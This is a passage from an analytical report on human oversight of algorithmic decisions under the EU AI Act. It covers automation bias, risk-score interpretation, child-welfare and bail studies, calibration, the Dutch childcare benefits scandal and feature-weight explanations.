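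*What is Human in Judgment?* also finds that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, so a course for recruiters would have to address both.

Working conditions may matter more than knowledge. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that a lighter mental load reduces automation bias, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* links complex tasks and time pressure to over-reliance. Both report that people who feel accountable for their decisions show less automation bias. The American judges who faced re-election are an exception, since they followed detention recommendations more often just before the vote. Perhaps accountability helps when someone examines how a person reached a decision, but does harm when the public notices only one kind of mistake.

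Besides courses, an employer can use "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case before they accept an output. It could also plant errors to test whether its recruiters catch more of them after training.

### A legal duty to enable awareness

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the legislative history to explain why it names only this one. Article 14 does not mention algorithm aversion or selective adherence.

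Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises at the deployer's workplace, where fatigue, workload and lack of accountability all contribute. Psychologists mostly regard automation bias as a problem of attention, and a provider that improves its screens and instructions still cannot give a tired recruiter fewer files. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26(2), the staffing rule, should be read as obliging deployers to enable awareness too, as far as they control the causes. This reading fits the purpose of the Act, although Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

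Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may try to meet the duty with only a notice, such as an on-screen warning about over-reliance. They consider this insufficient because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so measures to raise awareness have to work. The experiment with the labelled AI supports their concern. A provider that knows its warning changes nothing can hardly argue that the warning makes oversight effective.

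They also suggest that automation bias, if it occurs, could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in this duty. That inference is weaker, because people who know about automation bias can still show it. Its occurrence is better evidence that oversight as a whole was ineffective.

Either way, somebody would have to prove that the bias occurred. One bad decision is rarely enough proof, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the conditions of oversight, for example by checking time stamps for signs that people weren't paying attention.

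The right decision may also be unclear. In an example from Langer and colleagues, a provider considers a selection fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If an employer invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 75%, which fails the standard. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and she must follow EU non-discrimination law rather than the provider's threshold. If she accepts the AI's list, a court cannot easily tell whether she was biased or simply disagreed with the provider.

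A duty aimed only at over-reliance could also lead providers to encourage under-reliance. A company might design its filter to express so much doubt that recruiters override good recommendations, which would harm its customers and their applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk to keep humans in charge of decisions.

One proposal is that the technical standards should refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction, including all relevant biases. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. This is a sensible way to bring selective adherence into the rules without amending the Act. But the research is unsettled enough that a provider could probably find a study to support almost any design, so a requirement to test the actual product would be harder to evade.

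### The AI literacy duty after the Omnibus

Article 4 of the Act sets a more general rule on the AI literacy of staff. It has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. AI literacy means the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Automation bias would be an obvious topic for this training.

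The original Article 4 required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission wanted to drop this duty and make itself and the member states responsible for promoting literacy instead. Parliament and the member states kept the duty but weakened it (Mondaq, 2026). Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff.

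Mondaq advises companies to keep training people, and lists role-specific courses, internal guidance and regular awareness activities as suitable measures. But the law now requires an effort to train people, not a particular level of knowledge. If the supermarket chain offers its recruiters a serious course on the CV filter and they learn little, it has probably complied. Under the old wording, an authority had more reason to ask what the recruiters had learned.

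Article 26(2) is stricter than Article 4 for overseers of high-risk systems, because it requires the deployer to assign people who actually have the necessary competence and training. But that duty may never cover a CV filter that dates from before December 2027 and remains unchanged. Article 4 would then be, at most, the Act's only rule on what recruiters using the filter must learn.

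## What human knowledge adds to an AI output

Training can make overseers more careful, but an overseer improves on an AI system's output only if she brings something useful that the output does not already reflect. In the housing benefit office, a caseworker could bring three kinds of knowledge:

- Facts that the system lacks. The applicant lost her job yesterday, and no database shows it yet.
- Expertise in reading the facts on file. The system treats small weekly deposits in a bank statement as undeclared wages, while the caseworker recognises them as a sister's help with groceries.
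- Judgement about norms such as proportionality and hardship. A mother of a newborn has missed a deadline, and the caseworker has to decide whether that justifies stopping the rent payment.

A manager can check a fact against a document and test a caseworker's expertise by comparing their predictions with what happened later. But no later event proves a judgement about hardship right or wrong, so studies of accuracy mostly leave such judgements out.

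Human knowledge makes complementarity possible. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) distinguishes complementarity from reliance because, in complementarity, the human and the AI exchange information and can reach an answer neither proposed. For example, the system recommends refusing a payment that the caseworker would have granted in full. After comparing the income figures, she grants a reduced payment.

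### Updating a 30% risk

Suppose the system estimates a 30% risk that a claim will end in overpayment. The caseworker then learns that a partner has moved in with the claimant. This is four times as common among claims that end in overpayment (80%) as among the others (20%).

Out of 1,000 claims with this score, 300 will end in overpayment, and 240 of those involve a new partner. Of the other 700, 140 do. That makes 380 claims with a new partner, of which 240, or 63%, end in overpayment. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

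new odds = old odds × 4 = (0.30 / 0.70) × 4 ≈ 1.71, and 1.71 / (1 + 1.71) ≈ 63%.

If the caseworker asks and learns that there is no new partner, the risk falls to about 10%, because only 60 of the remaining 620 claims end in overpayment.

This assumes that the system did not know about the partner. If it did, the 30% already includes that fact, and without it the score would have been about 10%. A caseworker who then multiplies the odds by four counts the fact twice and gets 63%, when the right answer is still 30%. Green and Chen's participants made this kind of mistake when they raised their estimates for defendants with many convictions, which the tool had already counted.

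Partial overlap between the caseworker's knowledge and the system's inputs is harder to notice. For example, the system may have had no record of the partner but used a jump in the household's electricity consumption. Among claims with the same jump, a new partner might be only 1.5 times as likely when the risk is real as when it isn't, which would raise the probability of a real risk from 30% to 39%. To account for the overlap, the caseworker needs to know which inputs the system used.

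Even a perfect risk estimate does not settle whether to stop a payment, because the decision also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose wrongly stopping a payment is *c* times as bad as wrongly continuing it, and *p* is the probability that the payment should not continue. Stopping has an expected harm of *c* × (1 − *p*) and continuing has an expected harm of *p*, so the payment should stop only if *p* is above *c* / (*c* + 1). With *c* = 3, the threshold is 75%, and a claim at 63% stays in payment. If the family would lose its home, *c* might be 10 and the threshold 91%. The threshold rises because the judgement about hardship has changed, although the facts of the claim and the risk are the same.

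### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a tool calculates from administrative records such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare. The workers also know what the caller said. The tool labels the riskiest cases "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

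For some time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores workers saw on 11,802 reports with the scores they should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger where the tool had understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the understated ones and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the understated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

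The workers could do this without noticing the fault, because they could still open the correct records, and a serious case may have sounded serious on the phone. Their advantage therefore came largely from facts they got from sources other than the score. It would probably have been smaller if the county had given them the score instead of the records. These workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and people who learn it with the tool might check the records less. The workers were less successful with overstated scores, which they corrected noticeably only in the highest range.

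### Racial gaps in the same county

A related study examined whether Allegheny's workers made the tool's decisions more or less equal. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with corrected data from the county. The table covers the reports on which workers had a choice.

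| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's racial disparity by 10.8 points compared with full automation. But the gap in the workers' own decisions hardly changed when the tool was introduced, so they seem to have kept their earlier pattern rather than corrected the tool case by case. In the simulation, full automation would also have led to investigations of more children in both groups, and the disparity might look different at a stricter threshold.

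The corrected data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it (51.0% to 46.5%). In the new analysis, the workers were more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also object to the comparison because it judges workers by outcomes that the tool predicts but the workers were not trying to predict.

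### A randomised trial in Colorado

Neither Allegheny study could show whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided together whether to investigate. They could see a risk score for a random selection of families. The score ranged from 1 to 20 and reflected the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children.

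The tool summarised the family's history but did not use the current allegation as an input. The workers knew this, so they could combine the allegation with the score without counting it twice.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. Hospital admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, although this fall was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068).

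The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better which children to investigate, on grounds other than the score. When the score was visible, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when it was not. The teams' notes also mentioned family structure and changes over time slightly more often. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together the family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation.

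The evidence that the score helped the workers is fairly good but not overwhelming, because Grimon and Mills specified the six kinds of visit in advance but not how they would combine them, and they detected no fall in repeat reports or removals. The evidence for complementarity is weaker. State law requires an investigation of certain allegations whatever the score, so the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead simulated an algorithm that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, and made assumptions in its favour. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the teams with the score did slightly better than the simulated algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

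### The bail judges who beat the algorithm

The evidence on bail is less encouraging. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and comparing the two groups provides the most useful evidence available on what makes human knowledge valuable.

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city on the American east coast. A lenient judge releases more high-risk defendants than a strict one, so comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the share of those released who missed court or were rearrested with the share expected among the 80% the algorithm rated lowest risk.

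Some of those 80% had been jailed, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the study could estimate the missing outcomes from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and used the recorded information in much the same way. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race.

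Weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. This is like raising the estimate in the earlier example towards 63% when it should have stayed near 30%. After hearing about a released defendant who had been arrested for serious violence, weaker judges detained more low-risk people in unrelated cases. Years of experience made no measurable difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

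An overseer therefore needs both access to extra facts and the expertise to tell which of them matter. Most judges in this court lacked that expertise. They also had little chance to learn anything new from the defendant, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. The Colorado teams, by contrast, had a detailed account of a new allegation and discussed it with colleagues.

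### The randomised trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems at first to contradict these findings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge either required cash bail or released the person without a deposit. The judge saw a recommendation from a risk assessment tool in a random half of the cases.

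The judge's decision differed from the tool's in 30% of cases when the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, and in about 25% when the judge did. Seeing the recommendation did not measurably change the judge's error rate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also recommended cash bail too often when Ben-Michael and colleagues gave it the same information about each person.

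Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the choice of threshold. In cases where the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail in about 37% and the judge imposed it in 25%. A stricter threshold produces more unnecessary bail even if the tool ranks people by risk as well as the judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate constant. The Dane County comparison includes it, which makes sense for a court that wants to know what would happen if it followed the tool as configured.

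The result also depends on how bad one considers each kind of error. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better only if one unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as one missed court date that bail might have prevented. For new violent offences, which are much rarer, the threshold is 0.35. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio tested. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Grimon and Mills point out that the experiment evaluated only one judge. If that judge belonged to the top 10% in Angelova and colleagues' sense, the two studies would agree quite well.

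### Results across many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) measured the average loss, mentioned earlier, when humans and AI decide together. Combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes two opposite results behind the average. Where humans were better than the AI, the combination beat humans alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below the AI alone. Combinations still beat humans working alone by 0.64 on average, which is compatible with the losses. For example, if a caseworker gets 60 cases right, the system 80 and the pair 75, the pair gets 15 more right than the caseworker alone but 5 fewer than the system alone. An office that wants to justify its human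 reviewer has to explain the 5-case loss, even though a software company can truthfully advertise the 15-case gain.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task, and know where their advantage lies, also judge better when to follow the AI. Grimon and Mills relate their results to this suggestion. It fits the Colorado teams, who knew that the score left out the allegation.

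Later work has not overturned the main finding. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect when Vaccaro and colleagues analysed them separately, which might have been an early sign of improvement. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis in which AI agents find new studies and extract the results, estimates the loss at 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The two intervals overlap, so the loss has not clearly grown, but there is little sign that it has disappeared.

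Complementarity does occur with language models. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made decisions with a language model's help did about 10% better than people alone or the model alone, whichever did better. The experiment involved stock orders, where success is much easier to define than in a benefit decision.

The average result of these experiments is a poor guide to any particular welfare office, because results vary between studies far more than chance would explain. Experiments that give the human and the AI the same file also remove one of the human's main advantages, the ability to get information that isn't in the file. They compare the human's expertise with the AI's, so we can learn little from them about a caseworker who can telephone the claimant.

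### Whether better models narrow the human contribution

Expertise in reading a case file is the human contribution most likely to lose value as AI improves. There will be more tasks that AI does better alone, and on such tasks adding a human reviewer has usually lowered accuracy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cautions that the experiments behind this finding mostly used classifiers and predate the most advanced language models. People may work differently with a system that can answer questions about a case, so the size of the loss in accuracy could change.

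The advantage people have from knowing facts that an AI system lacks depends partly on what data an organisation gives the system. In Colorado, the tool did not use the text of new allegations because nobody uploaded it to the state's servers. A language model could read that text today. Similarly, a caseworker may know about a letter that is missing from the system's data, but could lose that advantage if someone scans the letter.

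Grimon and Mills suggest that withholding some inputs from the tool may be essential to complementarity, because it gives workers a clear contribution to make and reminds them to make it. This is plausible, but they did not test a tool that included the allegation. If such a tool would have protected more children, withholding the information would preserve the workers' role but leave more children at risk. In other settings, privacy is a better reason to limit inputs. A welfare office could make its system more accurate by giving it claimants' messages and medical files, but this would seriously intrude on their privacy.

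Facts that nobody has recorded are harder for a system to obtain. A caseworker can visit a home, notice that a claimant did not understand a question, or ask where the weekly deposits come from. An AI system could ask claimants some questions too, so this advantage may not last. For now, it is a reason to give caseworkers time to talk to people, because a reviewer who only reads the system's file has no unrecorded facts to add.

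Direct evidence on current models is thin. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child-welfare agency to analyse case notes with language models. The models could help to track a family's progress towards agreed goals, but they missed developments that required judgement based on social-work training, which were the ones practitioners wanted help with. The study used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, so the best models of late 2026 may not fail in the same way.

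The claim that humans will always reason better about hardship is also a weak basis for human oversight, because a current model can argue competently about whether a penalty is proportionate and some caseworkers cannot. Authority is a better basis. People who can answer to the claimant, a court and voters should decide how much hardship the public should accept to prevent overpayments. A system does not gain that authority by predicting overpayments more accurately.

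### Discretion as protection and as a source of bias

Defenders of discretion argue that general rules produce unjust results in unusual cases, and that officials must be free to depart from them. Critics reply that this freedom lets officials act on their prejudices. The child-welfare evidence supports both arguments, sometimes within the same office.

In Colorado, an algorithm deciding alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no sign that this would have further reduced harm to them. Human judgement probably protected those families from unnecessary scrutiny. But without the algorithm's risk score, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children at a similar risk. This difference largely disappeared when workers had the score, though the trial included only 170 Black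 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Access to the score also appeared to narrow gaps in harm between groups, but the result was not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in their statistical procedure.

In bail decisions, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. This suggests that an office need not choose between accuracy and equal treatment when it decides how much discretion to allow. It also fits the survey, since a judge who gives weight to race instead of relevant facts is likely to be both less accurate and less fair. Selective adherence would have the same effect.

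Discretion can also treat people unequally without any prejudice. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) starts from a conflict between two reasonable aims, helping the most vulnerable household and helping the one that would benefit most. In its model, a caseworker follows an official rule that puts the most vulnerable first, but she can make a limited number of exceptions. Suppose she has one exception left and two days to use it. Tomorrow there is a 50% chance of a case in which an exception would do good, and the average gain in such a case is 10. Saving the exception is therefore worth 5, so she should use it today only for a gain of at least 5. She would refuse a household with a gain of 4 today, but would grant it the exception if it arrived tomorrow, the last day.

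In data on homelessness services in St. Louis, decisions also varied with timing. Caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of a type of housing when places in it had recently become free, and their exceptions peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Pokharel and colleagues warn that staffing and intake schedules could explain the calendar pattern. Either way, two households with the same needs may be treated differently because they applied on different days, and neither can know this or contest it.

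A sensible rule for overrides would therefore depend on what kind of knowledge the caseworker is using. If she overrides a score because the system lacked a fact, she can name the fact, and the office can later check whether such facts predicted outcomes. If she only reads the same file differently, she should have a track record of reading files better than the system does, and the bail results suggest that most people would not have one. A short note of her reason would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

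Overrides for hardship need a different standard, because an accuracy test would count many of them as mistakes. A caseworker who keeps paying families with a 63% risk of overpayment, because they would otherwise lose their homes, will overpay more often than not, but each decision may still be right.

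## What overseers need to know about the system

The social workers in Colorado could combine a new allegation with the risk score because they knew the score left it out. Under the AI Act, overseers will depend mainly on the provider for this kind of knowledge. Article 13 requires providers to inform deployers about how a high-risk system works and performs in general, and Article 12 requires the system to keep logs. Both articles take effect at the same time as Article 14.

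### From the manual to the caseworker's screen

Paragraph 1 of *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use, which cover among other things:

- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, the metrics behind that figure, and circumstances that could reduce it
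- known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- its performance for particular people or groups, "when appropriate"
- specifications for the input data, again "when appropriate"
- the human oversight measures, including any tools for interpreting outputs.

A provider of a welfare tool could hardly argue that how well the tool performs for different groups is irrelevant. But Article 13 does not specify which groups and error rates the instructions for use must cover.

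The instructions are for the deployer, so a manual could comply with Article 13 and never leave the purchasing department. *Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that the information should suit the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the intended deployers, with examples of the system's limitations where appropriate. Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition, deployers must use and monitor the system according to the instructions. A welfare office therefore has good reason to turn the manual into something a caseworker can use while she has a file open. For an invented fraud-detection tool, it might look like this:

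| What the caseworker needs to know | Possible wording on the screen |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the output | "This claim resembles past fraud. Most flagged claims are honest." |
| Inputs used and not used | "Uses tax records and declared income. Does not use letters or anything from the past two weeks." |
| Typical failures | "Often mistakes irregular income for undeclared income." |
| Error rates by group | "Wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants, but 18% of those who are self-employed." |
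| Signs of an unusual case | "The training data contained only 12 similar claims." |

### What a flag on a claim means

Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the legitimate ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

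Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged claims are fraudulent, or about 14%.

The 14% figure gives the caseworker a starting point for weighing whatever else she finds in the file. It is far below the 75% threshold for stopping a payment in the earlier calculation, so the flag is only a reason to look more closely. A "high risk" label on the screen would be true in a sense, since a flagged claim is seven times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim, but she could read it as probable guilt.

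Other true figures can be much less helpful. The tool classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so the provider can describe it as 90% accurate, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. The provider may also have tested the tool on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent. There, 89% of the flags would be right, because the tool would flag 80 of every 100 fraudulent claims and 10 of every 100 honest ones. In an office where only 1% of claims are fraudulent, 7.5% of the same tool's flags would be right. The office therefore has to work out what share of flags would be right for its own claims.

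### Logs as a source of that figure

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly so that deployers can monitor how they operate. If the office compares the logged flags with the results of its investigations, it can replace the provider's estimate of how often flags are correct with its own and notice when that rate changes. To learn how many frauds the tool misses, the office would also have to check a random sample of unflagged claims.

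Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short if the office calculates the final amount of a benefit after the end of the year. A draft CEN and CENELEC standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for enquiry in May 2026. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft would require logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

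For most systems, Article 12 does not specify whether the logs must record what the overseer did. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified a match. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient when people and AI work together. It proposes that logs also record the points at which oversight took place and who made the final decision. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and one court case, so it does not show that such logs improve oversight. With such logs, the welfare office could at least tell whether a caseworker opened the bank statements before proceeding.

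### Calibration, overall and by group

Many tools show a percentage instead of a flag. The percentage is calibrated if it matches what happens: among all claims with a score of 30%, about 30% should turn out to have the predicted problem. In symbols, with *s* as the score,

P(problem | score = *s*) = *s*, for every value of *s*.

Suppose 1,000 claims receive a score of 30% for the risk of overpayment, and 300 of them result in overpayment. The score is perfectly calibrated at this level, but it could still be wrong for both groups in the table.

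| Claimants with a score of 30% | Number | Overpaid | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term residents | 800 | 280 | 35% |
| Recent arrivals | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

This could happen if the tool treats gaps in official records as a warning sign, because recent arrivals normally have gaps that may be suspicious for someone who has lived in the country for forty years. A caseworker who trusts the 30% figure will overestimate the risk for recent arrivals by a factor of three.

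The provider should correct the score for recent arrivals rather than add a note asking caseworkers to reduce it. With a note, caseworkers would be treating claimants differently because of a characteristic closely related to nationality, and each might make a different adjustment. A warning on the screen is easier to defend for a group such as the self-employed, because the caseworker can ask for this year's accounts.

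Calibration within each group still does not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose a tool gives only two scores, 10% and 50%, and both are correct for both groups. If 100 of 1,000 long-term residents get the higher score, 50 of them are honest, which is about 6% of the honest people in that group. If 400 of 1,000 recent arrivals get it, 200 of them are honest, which is about 27% of the honest people in theirs. Honest recent arrivals are then more than four times as likely to face an investigation.

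### Whether confidence and accuracy figures help

A risk score is different from the confidence behind it. A score of 30% may be based on thousands of similar claims or on twelve. In experiments, however, "confidence" usually means the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Participants who saw the AI's confidence relied on the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge of their own that makes up for the AI's errors. A warning of low confidence is therefore most useful to a caseworker who can investigate further, for example by telephoning the claimant.

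The evidence on accuracy figures is similar. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that a model's stated accuracy affected how much laypeople trusted it, but that the effect depended on the accuracy they then observed. In a welfare office, caseworkers may wait months to learn whether a flag was right, so the stated figure could influence them for much longer. The figure can also go out of date. The doctors and students who classified heart sounds mostly failed to notice when their system's accuracy collapsed, and an outdated figure of 90% on the screen would probably not have made them more suspicious.

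Both studies used laypeople and fairly simple prediction tasks, so they are weak evidence about experienced caseworkers. But they suggest that a confidence display is worth testing with its intended users before an office relies on it.

### Too much information, and trade secrets

Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise" and "complete", and these aims conflict. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see the model's inner workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

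A caseworker with four minutes per file cannot read five notices each time. In the example screen above, only the last line and perhaps the typical failure change from claim to claim. The rest could go on one page that she studies in training and can open when she needs it. Warnings also have to be fairly rare, because she will soon stop reading them if half of all claims count as unusual.

Trade secrecy is a limited objection to sharing this information, though providers may raise it for some items, as SCHUFA did for its credit scores. Article 13 does not list source code or weights among the contents of the instructions, and a caseworker would have little use for them. Telling her that 14% of flags are right, or that recent letters are missing from the data, reveals very little about how to build the model. A full list of inputs is more sensitive, but the office can agree to keep it confidential,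 and it has the most bargaining power before it buys the system.

An office may also worry that fraudsters could learn to avoid the flags. That is a reason to withhold details from the public, but a poor reason to withhold them from the office's own caseworkers. Agencies can be very secretive about these systems. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, needed public records requests and months of negotiation to obtain Rotterdam's welfare risk model. It also observes that some agencies deploy such systems without necessarily understanding them.

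### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the best-known European case, the information that overseers lacked was within their own organisation. From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax administration, used its own "risk classification model" to select applications for manual review. The model was one part of a much larger scandal. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often after minor mistakes, and the government fell in January 2021.

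The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model's use for childcare benefit in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model compared each application with earlier correct and incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between home and childcare. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and those with the highest scores went to caseworkers. The authority found that caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a score. Amnesty International reports the same but relies on the authority's investigation. The tax administration gave better support for the finding when it stated in writing that caseworkers did not know why the system had selected a case.

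One of the hidden indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign applicant's entitlement depended on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that. A caseworker who had known this could have checked the person's right of residence and given nationality no further weight. The authority could confirm the indicator's use only from March 2016 to October 2018, partly because nobody had documented the model's earlier training.

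Caseworkers also needed to know what the score predicted. The model was meant to find applications with errors. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that its use had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud, according to the official study *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The Dutch state secretary for finance told parliament in a letter that the scores also reached teams that investigated fraud (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). An investigator who knows nothing else about the score can easily mistake a high number for evidence of dishonesty.

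The model selected almost 93,000 applications for housing and childcare benefit, and caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of them. That percentage is not a fraud rate. The state secretary acknowledged that until late 2019 the office applied the rules so strictly that a caseworker could stop and reclaim childcare benefit over missing information or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. Under such rules, a model that finds small mistakes will seem very successful.

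The 2024 study found no sign that caseworkers treated applications selected by the model more harshly than those selected by other checks. But the applications in both comparison groups also counted as high risk, and the group for housing benefit proved unsuitable. The study therefore cannot show how caseworkers would have treated the same applications without a high-risk label. Amnesty International reports that selection led to immediate suspension of payments, but the 2024 study found that new applicants had to wait during the review while existing recipients continued to receive their previous amount.

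Better information would probably have helped. A caseworker might have objected to the nationality indicator or stopped treating the score as grounds to suspect fraud. But it would not have changed the strict rules, which also harmed people the model never selected. A caseworker who knew exactly how the model worked might still have had to reclaim a year of childcare benefit over an unpaid contribution.

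## Explanations of individual outputs

An explanation of each output might have shown the Dutch caseworkers which indicators produced a high score. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, "where applicable", a system's ability to explain its outputs. But the Act does not prescribe any kind of explanation, and some kinds reveal much more than others.

An invented applicant illustrates the differences. She applies to the supermarket chain for a store manager job. She has eight years of retail experience and a 14-month gap for maternity leave, but her CV shows only the dates of her jobs. The CV filter gives her 58 points and does not propose her for an interview, because the lowest-scoring applicant on the interview list has 75.

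### Feature weights

Many tools explain a score by giving a number for each feature. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME, which the Joint Research Centre used in its experiment. Both fit a simple model that approximates the complicated one for inputs close to the case in question, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

Suppose a typical applicant has three years of experience and no gap. The filter would score four versions of the CV like this:

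| | No gap | 14-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of experience | 60 | 54 |
| Eight years of experience | 78 | 58 |

The gap lowers an inexperienced applicant's score by 6 points and an experienced applicant's by 20, perhaps because the filter discounts experience from before a break. SHAP starts from the typical CV, adds the applicant's features in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect across those orders. The gap's average effect is (−6 − 20) / 2 = −13, and the experience's is (18 + 4) / 2 = +11. Adding these to the typical CV's score of 60 gives the applicant's score, 60 + 11 − 13 = 58.

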